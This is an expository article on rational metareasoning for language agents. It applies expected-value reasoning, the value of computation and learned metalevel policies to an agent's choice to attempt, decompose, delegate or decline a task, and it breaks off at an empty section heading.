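# Rational metareasoning for language agents: whether to attempt, decompose or delegate a task

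## The choice an agent faces before it starts a task

A language agent is a software system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Most of these actions are tool calls, such as reading a file, running a program or searching the web, and the model uses each result to choose the next step. Rational metareasoning is a theory, several decades older than language models, of how a reasoner with limited time should decide which thinking or other work to do and when to stop. The theory bears on a decision that every language agent faces before it starts a task, which is whether to attempt the task, decompose it or delegate it.

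Broadly, the agent has four options. It can attempt the whole task alone. An agent with one failing test in a small program will normally read the function, change a line and run the test again. It can decompose the task into parts, solve them separately and combine the results. This suits moving a large program from one database library to another, because every module needs much the same change and few of the changes affect each other. The agent can also delegate all or part of the task to another agent, model or person. An agent that runs on a small, cheap model might pass a subtle timing bug to a stronger, more expensive one. Or it can decline the task. If a fault appears only on hardware the agent cannot reach, the most useful thing it can do is report that and stop.

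Decomposing and delegating often go together. In *LAGO* (2026), a "meta-agent" splits the user's task and assigns each part to an existing agent or a new one. They are still separate choices, because an agent can split a task and do every part itself, or hand over the whole task. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) add in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind framework, that delegation involves assigning responsibility and authority, which splitting a task does not. Whoever delegates must therefore weigh the risk that the other party fails, and monitor the work.

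### Expected value and the repair example

The standard way to compare uncertain options is by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* illustrates this with a bet that wins 20 euros or loses 10. The bet is worth 5 euros on average if the chance of winning is one half, and zero if the chance is one third.

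The same arithmetic applies to an agent's task. Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a fault in its software. A correct repair is worth 100. A wrong one costs 50, because somebody has to find the damage and undo it. An attempt costs 5 in computing and time, whether or not it works, and declining is worth 0. The units could be dollars. Write *p* for the probability that the agent's repair is correct. Then

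value of attempting = 100*p* − 50(1 − *p*) − 5 = 150*p* − 55.

At *p* = 0.6 the attempt is worth 35, so the agent should go ahead. The break-even point is *p* = 55/150, or about 0.37, and declining is better below that.

That threshold depends on the stakes, so no single threshold applies to all tasks. If a wrong repair lost 200 instead of 50, the value of attempting would be 300*p* − 205 and the break-even point would rise to about 0.68. An agent with a 0.6 chance of success should then decline, since attempting would lose 25 on average. If a wrong repair lost nothing, the break-even point would fall to 0.05.

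Mistakes about *p* also lower the agent's expected payoff. An agent that estimates *p* at 0.6 when it is really 0.3 will attempt the repair and lose 10 on average. If it estimates 0.3 when *p* is really 0.6, it will decline and forgo an average gain of 35. With these payoffs, underestimating *p* loses more than overestimating it, but the reverse would be true if the penalty for failure were large enough.

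In this deliberately simple example, the agent submits whatever it produces, without testing it first or trying again. Splitting the repair and passing it to a stronger model would each have different costs and a different probability of success, so each would need a separate calculation.

### Object level and metalevel

Work on the task itself, such as reading the faulty code, editing it and running the tests, is the object level. Deciding which of that work to do, who should do it and when to stop is the metalevel. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) illustrates the distinction with a game-playing program, which makes an object-level decision about which move to play and a metalevel decision about which sequences of moves to explore first. *Metareasoning*, an introduction to the field, describes the basic metalevel question in the older literature as whether to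 act or go on reasoning. The question is wider for a language agent because its work on a task mixes thinking with actions that change things, and because someone else may be able to do that work.

The controller is the component that decides what work comes next, and the worker is the one that does it. A single model can serve as both.

Metalevel work also takes time. Computing 150*p* − 55 is almost instant, but finding *p* may take much longer. An agent could spend an hour studying a program to learn whether it can make a ten-minute repair. Theorists encountered this problem long before language agents existed.

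### Bounded rationality, from Simon to Horvitz

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon objected that the expected-value rule requires people to specify the possible outcomes, value each one and attach probabilities to them. He saw no evidence that people do this, or can, in complex choices. He proposed a simpler test, which is whether an option is acceptable. Someone selling a house settles on $15,000 as an acceptable price and takes an offer that reaches it, without working out what every later buyer might pay. Simon also tried the idea on two middle-game chess positions. Sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations, but a search that aimed only at clearly won positions had to examine fewer than 100.

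This strategy, later called satisficing, saves a lot of work, but somebody still has to set the threshold. In the repair example, an agent that attempts whatever looks "good enough" needs a reason to set the threshold at 0.37 rather than 0.68. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, credit Simon's work with describing how real people and firms behave, but observe that it produced no general account of how a limited reasoner should proceed.

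Other theorists kept expected value but included the effort of thinking in the calculation. The statistician I. J. Good noted in 1952 that applying rational rules takes time and effort. In 1967 another statistician, Leonard Savage, described a problem case, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Under the standard theory, a person who must bet on a remote digit of π has to compute the digit first, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage wanted the theory to account for this effort but suspected that doing so would lead to paradox, though he could not show it.

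By then Ronald Howard had published a way to put a price on information. *The Fair Price to Pay a Spy* retells the example from Howard's 1966 paper. A construction company is about to submit a sealed bid for a government contract. The lowest bidder will win, and a spy could reveal the lowest competing bid. The company should pay the spy no more than that knowledge would add to its expected profit. The report is worth nothing if the company would submit the same bid whatever the spy reported.

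A computation resembles the spy's report because an agent spends resources on it in the hope of choosing better. Hay and colleagues credit Matheson with making this connection in 1968. Good made it independently in the same year, while considering how a chess program should search, and in 1971 distinguished two kinds of rationality. Type I is perfect rationality, which assumes that deliberation uses no resources. Russell and Subramanian quote his definition of Type II rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". The formal value of a computation, the central quantity in rational metareasoning, grew out of this idea.

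In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), Eric Horvitz, then at Stanford, examined how long a machine under time pressure should compute before it acts. In the main example, a computer monitors an intensive-care patient whose breathing is getting worse, and it must decide whether to start a costly treatment for a condition the patient may not have. A simulation estimates the probability of the condition, and the estimate becomes more precise the longer the simulation runs. Horvitz multiplies the value of the answer, which rises with time, by a discount factor obtained from a physician, which falls from one towards zero. The product rises to a peak and then declines. The computer should stop computing at the peak, although more computing would still improve the estimate.

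Horvitz then adds a second method, which gives a rough answer sooner but improves more slowly. Under the physician's original discount, the simulation reaches a higher peak value than the rough method. When the patient's oxygen level becomes critical, an answer loses value faster with delay, so the rough method becomes the better choice. An agent faces a similar choice when it can either repair a fault itself or wait for a slower, stronger model. Horvitz later built the approach into a system, Protos, which, according to *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, uses information about its own progress to find the ideal time to halt and act.

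Savage's worry persisted, because if thinking takes effort, so does thinking about how much to think. In a footnote to his 1987 paper, Horvitz concedes that the designer must impose a limit on metalevel effort to avoid an infinite regress. Russell and Subramanian judge full metalevel rationality "seldom useful", because the metalevel problem is often harder than the problem underneath it. Lin, Kolobov and colleagues later made this more exact in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*. They consider an agent such as a Mars rover that must plan while a sandstorm approaches, and prove that deciding optimally when to plan and when to move is at most polynomially harder than the planning itself. The extra work is still too large to ignore, so the rover would also have to decide how long to spend on that decision.

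Russell and Subramanian avoid this problem by seeking the best program that the available hardware can run, judged over all the situations it will meet, rather than the best deliberation on each occasion. Such a program can include a quick, imperfect metalevel rule. A quick estimate of *p* is therefore defensible in theory, even if unlimited study could produce a better one, provided that decisions based on it turn out well enough on average to justify the computation it takes.

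### Sub-agents and stronger models

For most of this history, the metalevel choice was among computations inside one program, such as which line of play to explore or how long to run a simulation. Agent software in 2026 offers larger choices, such as starting a sub-agent, a second agent with its own instructions and its own context (the text a model has in view as it works). *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on a personal-assistant system, describes the separate context as an underappreciated benefit because it keeps a bigger job from degrading the main agent's reasoning. The drawback is that the main agent hands over the task in ordinary prose, with no formal contract to catch anything it leaves out.

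The agent can often also choose which model does the work. The main agent in *AOrchestra* (2026) has two actions, delegating a subtask and submitting a final answer, and it must name a model each time it delegates. It has no separate action for declining a task. The software described in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) lets the main agent set the model, reasoning effort and service tier of each agent it starts. Designers used to fix capability and price in advance, but the agent can now choose them for each task.

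Much of the guidance on delegation consists of written advice. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* instructs the main agent to keep a subtask if its own next step depends on the result, or if the subtask is too difficult to delegate well. A prompt in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) tells the main agent to give helpers narrow assignments, not to assume that a helper has succeeded, and to reassign the work or take over after a failure. This advice is sensible, but it contains no probabilities or prices.

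*EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents built on small models, gives each task a numerical complexity score. It splits tasks that score above a threshold into two to five independent parts where it can, and assigns those above a second, higher threshold to a manager with specialized sub-agents. But complexity is a poor stand-in for *p*, because a model may easily complete a long, routine job that counts as complex and still fail at a one-line fix. The fixed thresholds also don't depend on how serious a wrong answer would be.

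Models with these powers can also choose badly. *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests how well models direct groups of helpers, lists common failures such as giving helpers vague roles like "check this", giving them overlapping duties, and picking models without regard to the subtask. One of its criteria is whether the structure of the task justifies the number of helpers. Tomašev and colleagues find that existing methods of splitting and delegating tasks rest on simple heuristics. They say an agent may do the task itself, use a sub-agent whose abilities it knows, turn to an outside agent it has come to trust, or try one it has never worked with. The expected cost and the agent's confidence may differ for each option.

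Those are the inputs to an expected-value comparison. The costs are fairly easy to find, since model providers publish prices and an agent's software can count tokens and minutes. The probabilities are harder to estimate. A general description of a model's strengths does not give the chance that this model, with these tools, will fix this particular fault. Someone has to estimate that chance from past successes and failures or from the model's own judgement, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that current models tend to be overconfident. An estimate can be consistently too high or too low, or it can fail to distinguish the repairs that will work from those that will not, and the formula 150*p* − 55 does not correct either error. Can learned estimates of *p*, and of the corresponding probabilities for splitting the task and for handing it over, support a principled choice among the four options?

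## The value of computation

An agent that is unsure of *p*, its chance of success, can investigate before it chooses. It can read more of the code, reproduce the fault, or try a change on a copy of the program. These steps take time and money, so the agent needs a way to tell which are worth taking.

In the repair example, an attempt is worth 150*p* − 55. The agent could instead restore last week's version of the program, which would certainly remove the fault but lose a week of new features. This option has an assumed value of 60. The agent estimates *p* at 0.9 if the fault is in a single function and 0.3 if it runs through the whole program, and it considers the two cases equally likely. Its overall chance of success is therefore 0.6, which makes the attempt worth 35. Without more information, it should restore the old version.

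Suppose the agent can also run a test that costs 4 and shows which case holds. If *p* is 0.9, the attempt is worth 80, so the agent should make it. If *p* is 0.3, the attempt is worth −10, so the agent should restore the old version for 60, as it would without the test. The average is 70, 10 more than the agent could expect without the test, so the net gain is 6.

Suppose instead that the old version were worth 85. Even the good result would raise the attempt's value only to 80, so the agent would restore the old version whatever the result. The test would then be worth nothing, and running it would waste 4.

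### Russell and Wefald's definition

In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald used this kind of calculation to control a program's reasoning. They treat each step of a search as a decision, like an action in the world, and measure its value in the same units. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2018) restates the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision from performing it and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of all the computations involved. The agent performs the computation with the highest value, and when none has a positive value, it stops and acts.

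"Continuing optimally" is the difficult part, because the agent would have to foresee every later computation and its possible results. Russell and Wefald therefore use a myopic rule, valuing each computation as if it were the last before acting. The repair test's myopic value of 6 is also its true value, because there was only one test to run.

Game-playing programs were the first proving ground. Suppose that a program's best move so far has an estimated value of α, and that it is considering a computation that might revise its estimate for a different move. Write *f*(*x*) for the probability density of that move's new estimate, *x*. Russell (1990), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, gives the expected benefit, before subtracting the cost, as

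expected benefit = ∫ (*x* − α) *f*(*x*) d*x*, taken over all *x* above α.

Only results that raise the other move's estimate above α add to a computation's value, because only those would make the program change its move. A computation that cannot do this has no value, however much it might shift the estimate. A computation about the move that already looks best has value only if it could lower that move's estimate below the runner-up's.

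Russell tested the method at Othello against alpha-beta search, a standard technique that skips lines of play that cannot affect the result. Both programs evaluated positions in the same way. The metareasoning program won six of eight games against a depth-six search and examined about 76,000 positions, while alpha-beta examined 4.6 million. Eight games are weak evidence of which program was stronger, and Russell had adjusted the penalty for using time so that his program would play at least as well as its opponent. The sixtyfold reduction in positions examined is the more impressive result.

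### The metalevel decision problem

Hay and colleagues put the whole sequence of choices into one formal model. It is a Markov decision process, which is a model of repeated choice where the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and the action taken. Here the state is the list of results the agent has obtained so far. The agent can perform any available computation, which costs *c* and adds a result to the list, or it can stop. When it stops, it takes the option with the highest expected utility given those results, and that expected utility is its reward. If the agent performs *N* computations, then

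value of a policy = expected value of (utility of the best option on stopping − *cN*),

where a policy is a rule that specifies what to do in every state. In the repair example the agent starts with an empty list, and its options are attempting the repair and restoring the old version. Running the test leads to one of two new states, and the agent stops in either.

This model resembles the better-known bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts. But each pull of a slot machine wins or loses real money, whereas a simulation usually takes the same amount of computation whether the option it examines is good or bad. Hay and colleagues point out that bandit methods therefore examine poor-looking options too rarely, and that they don't address when to stop. A language agent can face either problem. Trying a change on a disposable copy of a program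 is a simulation, but letting an unproven helper change the real program is more like pulling a slot machine's lever.

Hay and colleagues prove that under the optimal policy, the expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. The value of perfect information is what the agent would gain by knowing how each option would turn out. In the repair example, an agent with perfect information would attempt the repair in the 60% of cases where it succeeds, for a value of 95 each time after subtracting the cost of the attempt, and restore the old version in the rest. That averages 81, which is 21 more than the agent can get without any information. At 4 per test, the agent should expect to run at most 21/4, or about five, tests, however many are available, because running more would cost more on average than perfect information is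 worth.

The limit holds on average, but a single run can exceed it. Hay and colleagues describe a choice between an option that succeeds half the time and another that succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time. If each simulation subtracts little enough from the agent's utility, the agent should keep simulating the second option as long as its successes and failures differ by no more than one. The results can keep cancelling out, so no fixed number of simulations is always enough, although very long runs are exponentially rare. On an unlucky run, the agent may rightly lose more utility to deliberation than the decision was worth at the outset, because it cannot recover what it has already lost and the next simulation is still worth running.

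### Why the myopic rule stops too early

Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the myopic rule computes, the optimal policy does too. But the myopic rule can stop when the optimal policy would continue, because it often takes more than one result to change a decision.

In a variant of the repair example, the repair works only if two separate assumptions about the program both hold. Each holds with probability 0.8, so *p* is 0.64 and the attempt is worth 41. Restoring the old version is worth 70, and the agent can check either assumption for 4. If one check confirms its assumption, *p* rises to 0.8 and the attempt is worth 65, which is still less than 70. One check cannot change the choice, so under the myopic rule the agent runs neither.

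Yet if both checks come out well, the attempt is certain to succeed and is worth 95. An agent that runs the first check, and the second only if the first comes out well, attempts the repair 64% of the time and otherwise takes the 70. That averages 86. Subtracting an average of 7.2 for the checks leaves 78.8, which is 8.8 more than the agent gets under the myopic rule.

The rule can also choose the wrong first computation. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) describes a robot at the edge of a gap that may be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Climbing down a staircase is worth 2, jumping a hole is worth 1 and walking away is worth 0, but a wrong guess destroys the robot, so it must be certain before climbing or jumping. With time for one test, the robot should check whether it is inside a building, because only that test can identify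 a staircase for certain. With time for two, it should first drop something into the gap and listen for it to land. The result doesn't identify the gap by itself, but it determines which test the robot should run next. Starting with the drop raises the robot's expected utility from 1/3 to 5/12.

Russell and Wefald called their own assumption "untenable in general" in the same paper that reported its success at Othello. Callaway and colleagues note that the myopic rule is optimal when each computation adds less than the one before. According to Hay and colleagues, stopping is also optimal if the myopic rule would stop now and in every state that further computing could lead to. The two-assumption repair does not meet this condition, because once the first check has come out well, the second has a net value of 16.

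The same condition limits how many simulations an agent should run in one common problem. The agent compares a known option with one whose success rate could be anything from 0 to 1. It can simulate the unknown option as often as it likes, but each simulation carries a fixed penalty. The more simulations it has run, the less one more can move its estimate. If success is worth 1, then after *n* simulations the next is worth at most 1/(4(*n* + 3)) before subtracting the penalty. This bound keeps shrinking as *n* grows, so the agent should stop once it is no larger than the penalty. With a penalty of 0.01, the agent should never run more than 22 simulations.

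Hay and colleagues also propose a "blinkered" policy that looks any number of computations ahead but considers only one option at a time. In simulated choices among 25 options, it clearly beat the myopic rule, which soon reached a point where no single computation could alter the choice. For Go, they used a rougher method based on upper bounds on the value of further simulations. On a small board, a program that used these bounds to choose its simulations and decide when to stop won up to 64% of its games against the same program with a standard bandit method.

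### Why no fixed score gives the right order

A gambler can solve many bandit problems by scoring each machine on its own record alone and always playing the one with the highest score. Hay and colleagues use a three-option example to show that an agent cannot always choose which option to investigate in the same way, by storing one number for how worthwhile it is to investigate each option.

Option 1 is worth −1.5 or 1.5, with equal probability. Option 2 is worth 0.25 or 1.75, also with equal probability. Option 3 has a known value. The agent can observe the exact value of option 1 or option 2, and each observation reduces its result by 0.2. The table gives the expected result of each first move, including these reductions, assuming that the agent continues optimally.

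| Known value of option 3 | Observe option 1 first | Observe option 2 first | Stop at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 1.0125 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.1375 | 1.2 | 1 |

Options 1 and 2 are the same in both rows, but which one is better to investigate first depends on the value of option 3. When option 3 is worth 0, an agent that discovers that option 2 is worth only 0.25 must settle for 0.25 or do more computation to examine option 1. When option 3 is worth 1, the agent can fall back on it, so learning that option 2 is poor is much more useful. A score computed for each option separately would have to rank options 1 and 2 in the same order in both rows.

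Hay and colleagues prove that computing is worthwhile only when the value of a known alternative lies within a single interval, and that this interval, if it exists, includes the value of the best option the agent already has. The original repair test is worth its price of 4 when the old version is worth between −2 and 72. The test is most valuable when the old version is worth 35, because the old version and the attempt are then equally good and the agent has the most to gain from learning which to choose.

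For example, whether it is worth testing the cheap model on a task depends on what else the language agent could do.

### Information and decision value

When the old version was worth 85, the repair test had no value for the decision, even though it would have told the agent exactly which kind of fault it faced. The test would have supplied one full bit of information, the amount in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Many search and learning methods choose what to examine next by how much information it is likely to yield. Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, works out when expected information is a good substitute for the value of computation.

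Suppose that an agent's final output is a forecast, such as the probability that a repair will work, and that its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Tuisov proves that the expected information from a computation then equals its myopic value, ignoring the resources the computation uses. The equality no longer holds if the agent has to act on the forecast, because it then faces different penalties.

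Choosing the computation that yields the most information can work badly. Tuisov's proof uses a decision that depends on two unknown facts, as in this example with illustrative numbers. An agent must guess which of two equally likely formats a log file uses, with a penalty of 1 for a wrong guess. It must also guess whether a change will overwrite customer data, which has a probability of 0.1, with a penalty of 100 for a wrong guess. Checking the format yields one bit of information and reduces the expected penalty by 0.5. Checking the data yields only about 0.47 bits, because the agent is already fairly sure of the answer, but reduces the expected penalty by 10. An agent that seeks the most information checks the format and gets a twentieth of the available value. Tuisov shows that suitable numbers can make this fraction arbitrarily small.

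A computation that is expected to yield very little information about the facts that determine the loss cannot be worth much. Its myopic value before cost is at most the largest possible loss multiplied by the square root of half the expected information, measured in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With a largest loss of 100, a test expected to yield 0.0002 nats is worth at most 1, so an agent can skip it at a cost of 4 without further calculation. Expected information can therefore screen out useless steps, but it is a poor guide for choosing among the rest.

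Tuisov also warns against ranking computations by value divided by cost, as practical systems often do. A test worth 3 that costs 1 has a higher ratio than a test worth 10 that costs 4, but an agent that can run only one gains more from the second, a net 6 rather than 2.

All these results concern computations that do not change the world. Tuisov explicitly excludes cases where an intermediate step has effects of its own or where the agent alternates between deliberating and acting, which covers much of what language agents do. For example, an agent that edits a live database to see what happens changes its situation as well as its beliefs. The theory applies again if the agent works in a disposable copy. Lin and colleagues offer a more general model for cases like the Mars rover, in which the state includes both the situation in the world and the agent's progress in planning. In this model,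 thinking is an action the agent can choose like any other, and the world can change while the agent thinks, as when the sandstorm moves while the rover plans.

### The regress objection

Horvitz avoided an infinite regress by having the designer limit metalevel effort, but a limit imposed from outside doesn't show why it is rational to stop there. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022) uses retirement saving to illustrate this problem in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*. A person can choose how much to save, how to think about that question, and how to select a way of thinking about it. Each added choice makes the decision problem larger and seems as justified as the one before, so it is unclear which problem the person ought to solve.

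Some theorists have replied by extending the series until it settles at a limit that includes every possible way of deliberating. Thorstad objects that reaching this limit typically takes uncountably many steps, and that the result is little like any problem a limited reasoner faces. Jon Elster replied that at some level one should stop deliberating and accept what is good enough. Thorstad answers that this assumes what it needs to prove, because nothing guarantees that acting without further thought will turn out well enough. He adds that a person looking for a "good enough" option must still deliberate about what counts as good enough.

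Thorstad proposes judging an action separately from the way the agent decided on it. Each is rational if no available alternative has a higher expected value, but the value of a way of deciding also depends on the time and effort spent thinking. An agent that rationally follows a quick rule may therefore sometimes act irrationally, for example by attempting a repair that an hour's study would have ruled out.

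This seems the right way to treat a language agent, and it fits Russell and Subramanian's preference for a good program over perfect deliberation. It avoids an endless series of calculations, but it still requires a good quick rule, which may be hard to find.

### The hardness objection

Lin and colleagues give several reasons why their "at most polynomially harder" result is less encouraging than it sounds. Their construction runs the planner to completion to find out what it would do at each stage, which solves the planning problem and leaves no computation to save. They also assume that the agent knows in advance how its planner will behave. Without that knowledge, the agent would have to learn by trial and error, which is harder still.

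Conitzer and Sandholm show that the difficulty appears even in very simple cases. In one, a newspaper company has until 5 a.m. to improve the delivery routes in three cities, and it knows exactly how much each hour of computing would save in each city. With five hours available, its best option is to split them between the first two cities, which saves 2.5. With six, it should spend all of them on the third, which saves 4. The extra hour changes the whole plan, so the company can't build a good schedule just by adding to a shorter one. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that this kind of problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently.

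Choosing which of several options to evaluate is also NP-hard, even when each evaluation is a single step. The robot's problem of choosing tests to identify its surroundings is PSPACE-hard, and computer scientists generally believe that such problems are harder still. These results concern the worst case. The newspaper problem, for example, becomes easy if each additional hour in a city saves less than the hour before. Conitzer and Sandholm conclude only that the policies decision theory directly suggests are not always feasible, and they say they do not intend their results as an argument against metareasoning.

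### Learning the policy in advance

Callaway and colleagues have a program learn a metalevel policy beforehand, which an agent can then apply with little computation instead of solving the metalevel problem afresh for every task. If more computing never makes decisions worse on average, the improvement a computation can lead to is at least what the agent would gain by stopping right after it and at most the value of perfect information. Both bounds are easier to calculate than the improvement itself. The researchers estimate a computation's value as a weighted average of these bounds and the value of perfect information about only the facts the computation concerns, minus a weighted penalty for computing. The learning program tries different weights on many simulated problems and keeps those that yield the most reward.

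The method was close to optimal on the problems where Callaway and colleagues could calculate the optimal policy. On the selection problem of Hay and colleagues, with two to five options, it scored 0.654 on average, or 99.1% of the optimal policy's 0.660. The myopic rule scored 0.60, and always computing as much as possible scored 0.20. On small planning problems, the learned policy reached 98.4% of the optimum. The blinkered policy did very slightly better on the selection problem, but it takes more computing and does not apply directly to planning.

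Callaway and colleagues then counted the time spent on metareasoning. In their scenario, an emergency manager has 24 hours to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. The penalty is 1 for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate one that the tornado hits. Each weather simulation covers one city and takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. The learned policy took about one millisecond to choose the next simulation with 10 cities and three milliseconds with 30. Even when the researchers allowed 3.6 seconds for each choice, metareasoning displaced at most one simulation, and the manager made better decisions than when the simulations were divided evenly among the cities.

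This answers both objections well in practice. The regress stops because the program does its heavy metalevel computation once, before any task arrives, and the hardness results do not rule out a near-optimal policy. Other researchers have used the same approach to learn to choose among whole strategies, and to train language models with a reward based on the value of computation.

With this approach, the policy is no longer optimal, and for problems too large to solve exactly, nobody can measure how far it falls short. The training is worthwhile only if the agent meets similar problems many times, and choosing a computation must take much less compute than performing it. Language agents can often meet both conditions. A company's coding agent may attempt thousands of repairs a year, and a few milliseconds of arithmetic are trivial compared with the compute needed to run a model.

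Callaway and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs an exact model of the agent's own computations, including the results each one could produce and their probabilities. This is the hardest condition to meet. The researchers could write down such a model for the tornado problem because every simulation returns a yes or a no about one city. Nobody can do this for an hour of debugging by a language model, which may end in a correct repair, a plausible but wrong one, a useful clue or nothing. The value of the repair test was easy to calculate only because the example supplied the figures 0.9 and 0.3 and the even odds between them. A working agent has to estimate such numbers from experience.

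## Comparing attempt, decomposition and delegation in one decision rule

At *p* = 0.6, the repair is worth attempting if the only alternative is to decline. But the agent may have better alternatives. Suppose that a stronger model would repair the fault correctly with probability 0.9, for a fee of 25. Suppose also that the agent could split the repair into three independent parts, all of which have to be right. It would get each part right with probability 0.9, and the three together would cost 15. (The option of restoring last week's version no longer applies.)

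The same formula covers every option. If a correct result brings a benefit *B* and a wrong one a loss *L*, then an option that succeeds with probability *q* and costs *c* is worth

*Bq* − *L*(1 − *q*) − *c* = (*B* + *L*)*q* − *L* − *c*.

In the repair example, this is 150*q* − 50 − *c*.

| Option | Chance of success | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | – | 0 | 0 |
| Attempt | 0.6 | 5 | 35 |
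| Delegate | 0.9 | 25 | 60 |
| Decompose into three parts | 0.9³ = 0.729 | 15 | 44.35 |

The agent should delegate. Attempting would beat delegating only if *p* were above 115/150, or about 0.767, although it beats declining from 0.37 upwards. The general rule is

value of a task = the largest of 0, the value of attempting it, the value of delegating it to the best available helper, and the value of decomposing it in the best available way.

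This rule is recursive, because the value of decomposing a task depends on how the agent handles each part, and each part presents the same choice again. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) describes agents that can hand sub-tasks to new copies of themselves, which can do the same in turn, so that one task grows into a tree. The survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that no depth of decomposition suits every case, because one component can solve directly what another has to split. Under the joint rule, the agent stops splitting wherever attempting or delegating a part is worth more than splitting it again.

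### What a part is worth

Completing one of a repair's three parts is useless by itself, so the stakes of each part come from the whole task. If *r* is the probability that all the other parts succeed, a part that succeeds with probability *q* contributes (*B* + *L*)*rq* to the value of the whole. The agent should choose the option for that part that maximizes this contribution minus the option's cost.

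In the example, *r* is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Raising one part's chance of success from 0.9 to 0.99 is worth 150 × 0.81 × 0.09, or about 10.9, so the agent should spend up to that much extra to use a stronger model for that part. If the other two parts each had a 0.5 chance of success, the same improvement would be worth about 3.4.

Choosing a model for one part at a time can go wrong in much the same way as the myopic rule. Suppose the stronger model costs an extra 11.5 per part. Upgrading any one or two parts slightly lowers the value of the plan, but upgrading all three raises it from 44.35 to about 46, because each improvement makes the others more valuable. If the extra cost is only 5 per part, upgrading all three raises the plan's value to about 65.5, more than that of delegating the whole repair. An agent that assumed it would do every part itself would value decomposition at 44.35 and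 miss this option.

### The quantities in the rule

The example supplied every number. In practice they would have to come from different people, and some of them may be available to nobody.

| Quantity | Who could know it |
|---|---|
| Benefit of a correct result, loss from a wrong one, consequences of declining | The person or company that sets the task |
| The agent's own chance of success | Nobody directly; the agent or its operator can estimate it from earlier tasks |
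| The agent's own cost | The operator, roughly in advance and exactly afterwards |
| A helper's chance of success | Nobody directly; anyone who has used the helper on similar work can estimate it |
| A helper's fee | The provider knows the price per token, but the total depends on how long the helper works |
| The possible ways to split the task | Nobody has a full list; the agent has to think of them |
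| Each part's chance of success | As for a whole task, but with fewer earlier cases, since the part may be new |
| Whether the parts tend to fail together, and whether correct parts combine into a correct whole | Someone who has followed similar splits to the end |

The last row is easy to overlook, but it can change the decision. If each part succeeds with probability 0.9 but the parts are not independent, the chance that all three succeed is between 0.7, if no two ever fail together, and 0.9, if they always fail together. Decomposing is then worth between 40 and 70, and at the top of that range it beats delegating. Parts tend to fail together when their failures share a cause, such as a misreading of the task.

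The figure of 44.35 also assumes that three correct parts always make a correct repair, and that nobody checks the parts before combining them. If correct parts fitted together only 91% of the time, decomposing would be worth slightly less than attempting. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) identifies a related problem in training. The choice of subtasks often decides whether the whole tree succeeds, but a reward for solving subtasks does not measure whether they were the right ones to create. An agent could therefore become very good at solving its subtasks while still failing whole tasks.

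### Learning what each strategy is worth

The closest precedent for the joint rule comes from psychology. People also have several ways of doing a task, and working out the costs and benefits of each in full would often take longer than the task. Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, propose that people learn to predict these costs and benefits instead. In their model,

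value of a strategy on a problem = expected utility of the result − (value of time × expected time taken).

The psychologist John Anderson used a similar formula in 1990, *P*·*G* − *C*, where *P* is the probability of reaching a goal, *G* the goal's value and *C* the cost. Lieder and Griffiths also make both predictions depend on features of the individual problem, such as the length of a list to be sorted. The model learns how much weight to give each feature from the results of earlier problems. To explore strategies it has little data on, it draws a random set of weights before each choice, from those that are plausible given earlier results, and picks the strategy that scores best under them. Without some exploration, an agent that had one bad early experience with a helper might never use it again.

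In the first experiment, 100 people practised two methods of sorting numbers. Cocktail sort is quick for short or nearly sorted lists but very slow for long lists in roughly reverse order, where merge sort is better. The participants then said which method they would use for each of a series of new lists. They chose merge sort for 82% of the long, nearly reversed lists and for 30% of the long, nearly sorted ones. Overall, 83% of participants chose merge sort more often where it was the better method, compared with 70.5% of the model's simulated participants. Rival models that learned only how well each method worked on average failed this test, because cocktail sort had been faster on most of the practice lists. Both methods always sort correctly, so the experiment tested predictions of time, not success.

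Other experiments used gambles whose payoffs stayed hidden until the participant clicked on them. When thinking was not worth the time it took, people learned to think less. The share of problems on which they looked at any payoff fell from 37% to 19%, with no significant change in the average reward per decision. When low-stakes gambles became the only way to earn anything, people looked at payoffs in 59% of them instead of 49%.

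The evidence that people fit the strategy to the individual problem is weaker. In the fourth experiment, half the problems suited a shortcut relying on the single best indicator, and the other half required weighing all the indicators. People's choices matched those of the right strategy 76% of the time, whereas using either strategy throughout would have scored 50%. But Lieder and Griffiths concede that participants may have used another strategy that works on both kinds of problem. In an older data set, where one strategy suited every problem a participant saw, a simpler model that learned only averages fitted people's choices better, with about half the error.

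That exception makes sense, because averages are enough when the tasks are all alike. A coding agent's repairs vary, so it needs estimates for each one. The model is of limited help in making them. The researchers supplied both the features and the list of strategies, whereas a language agent has to work out which features of a repair matter and find its own ways to split it. The participants also did all the work themselves, without delegating, and a slow sort did no damage.

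### When an attempt changes the world

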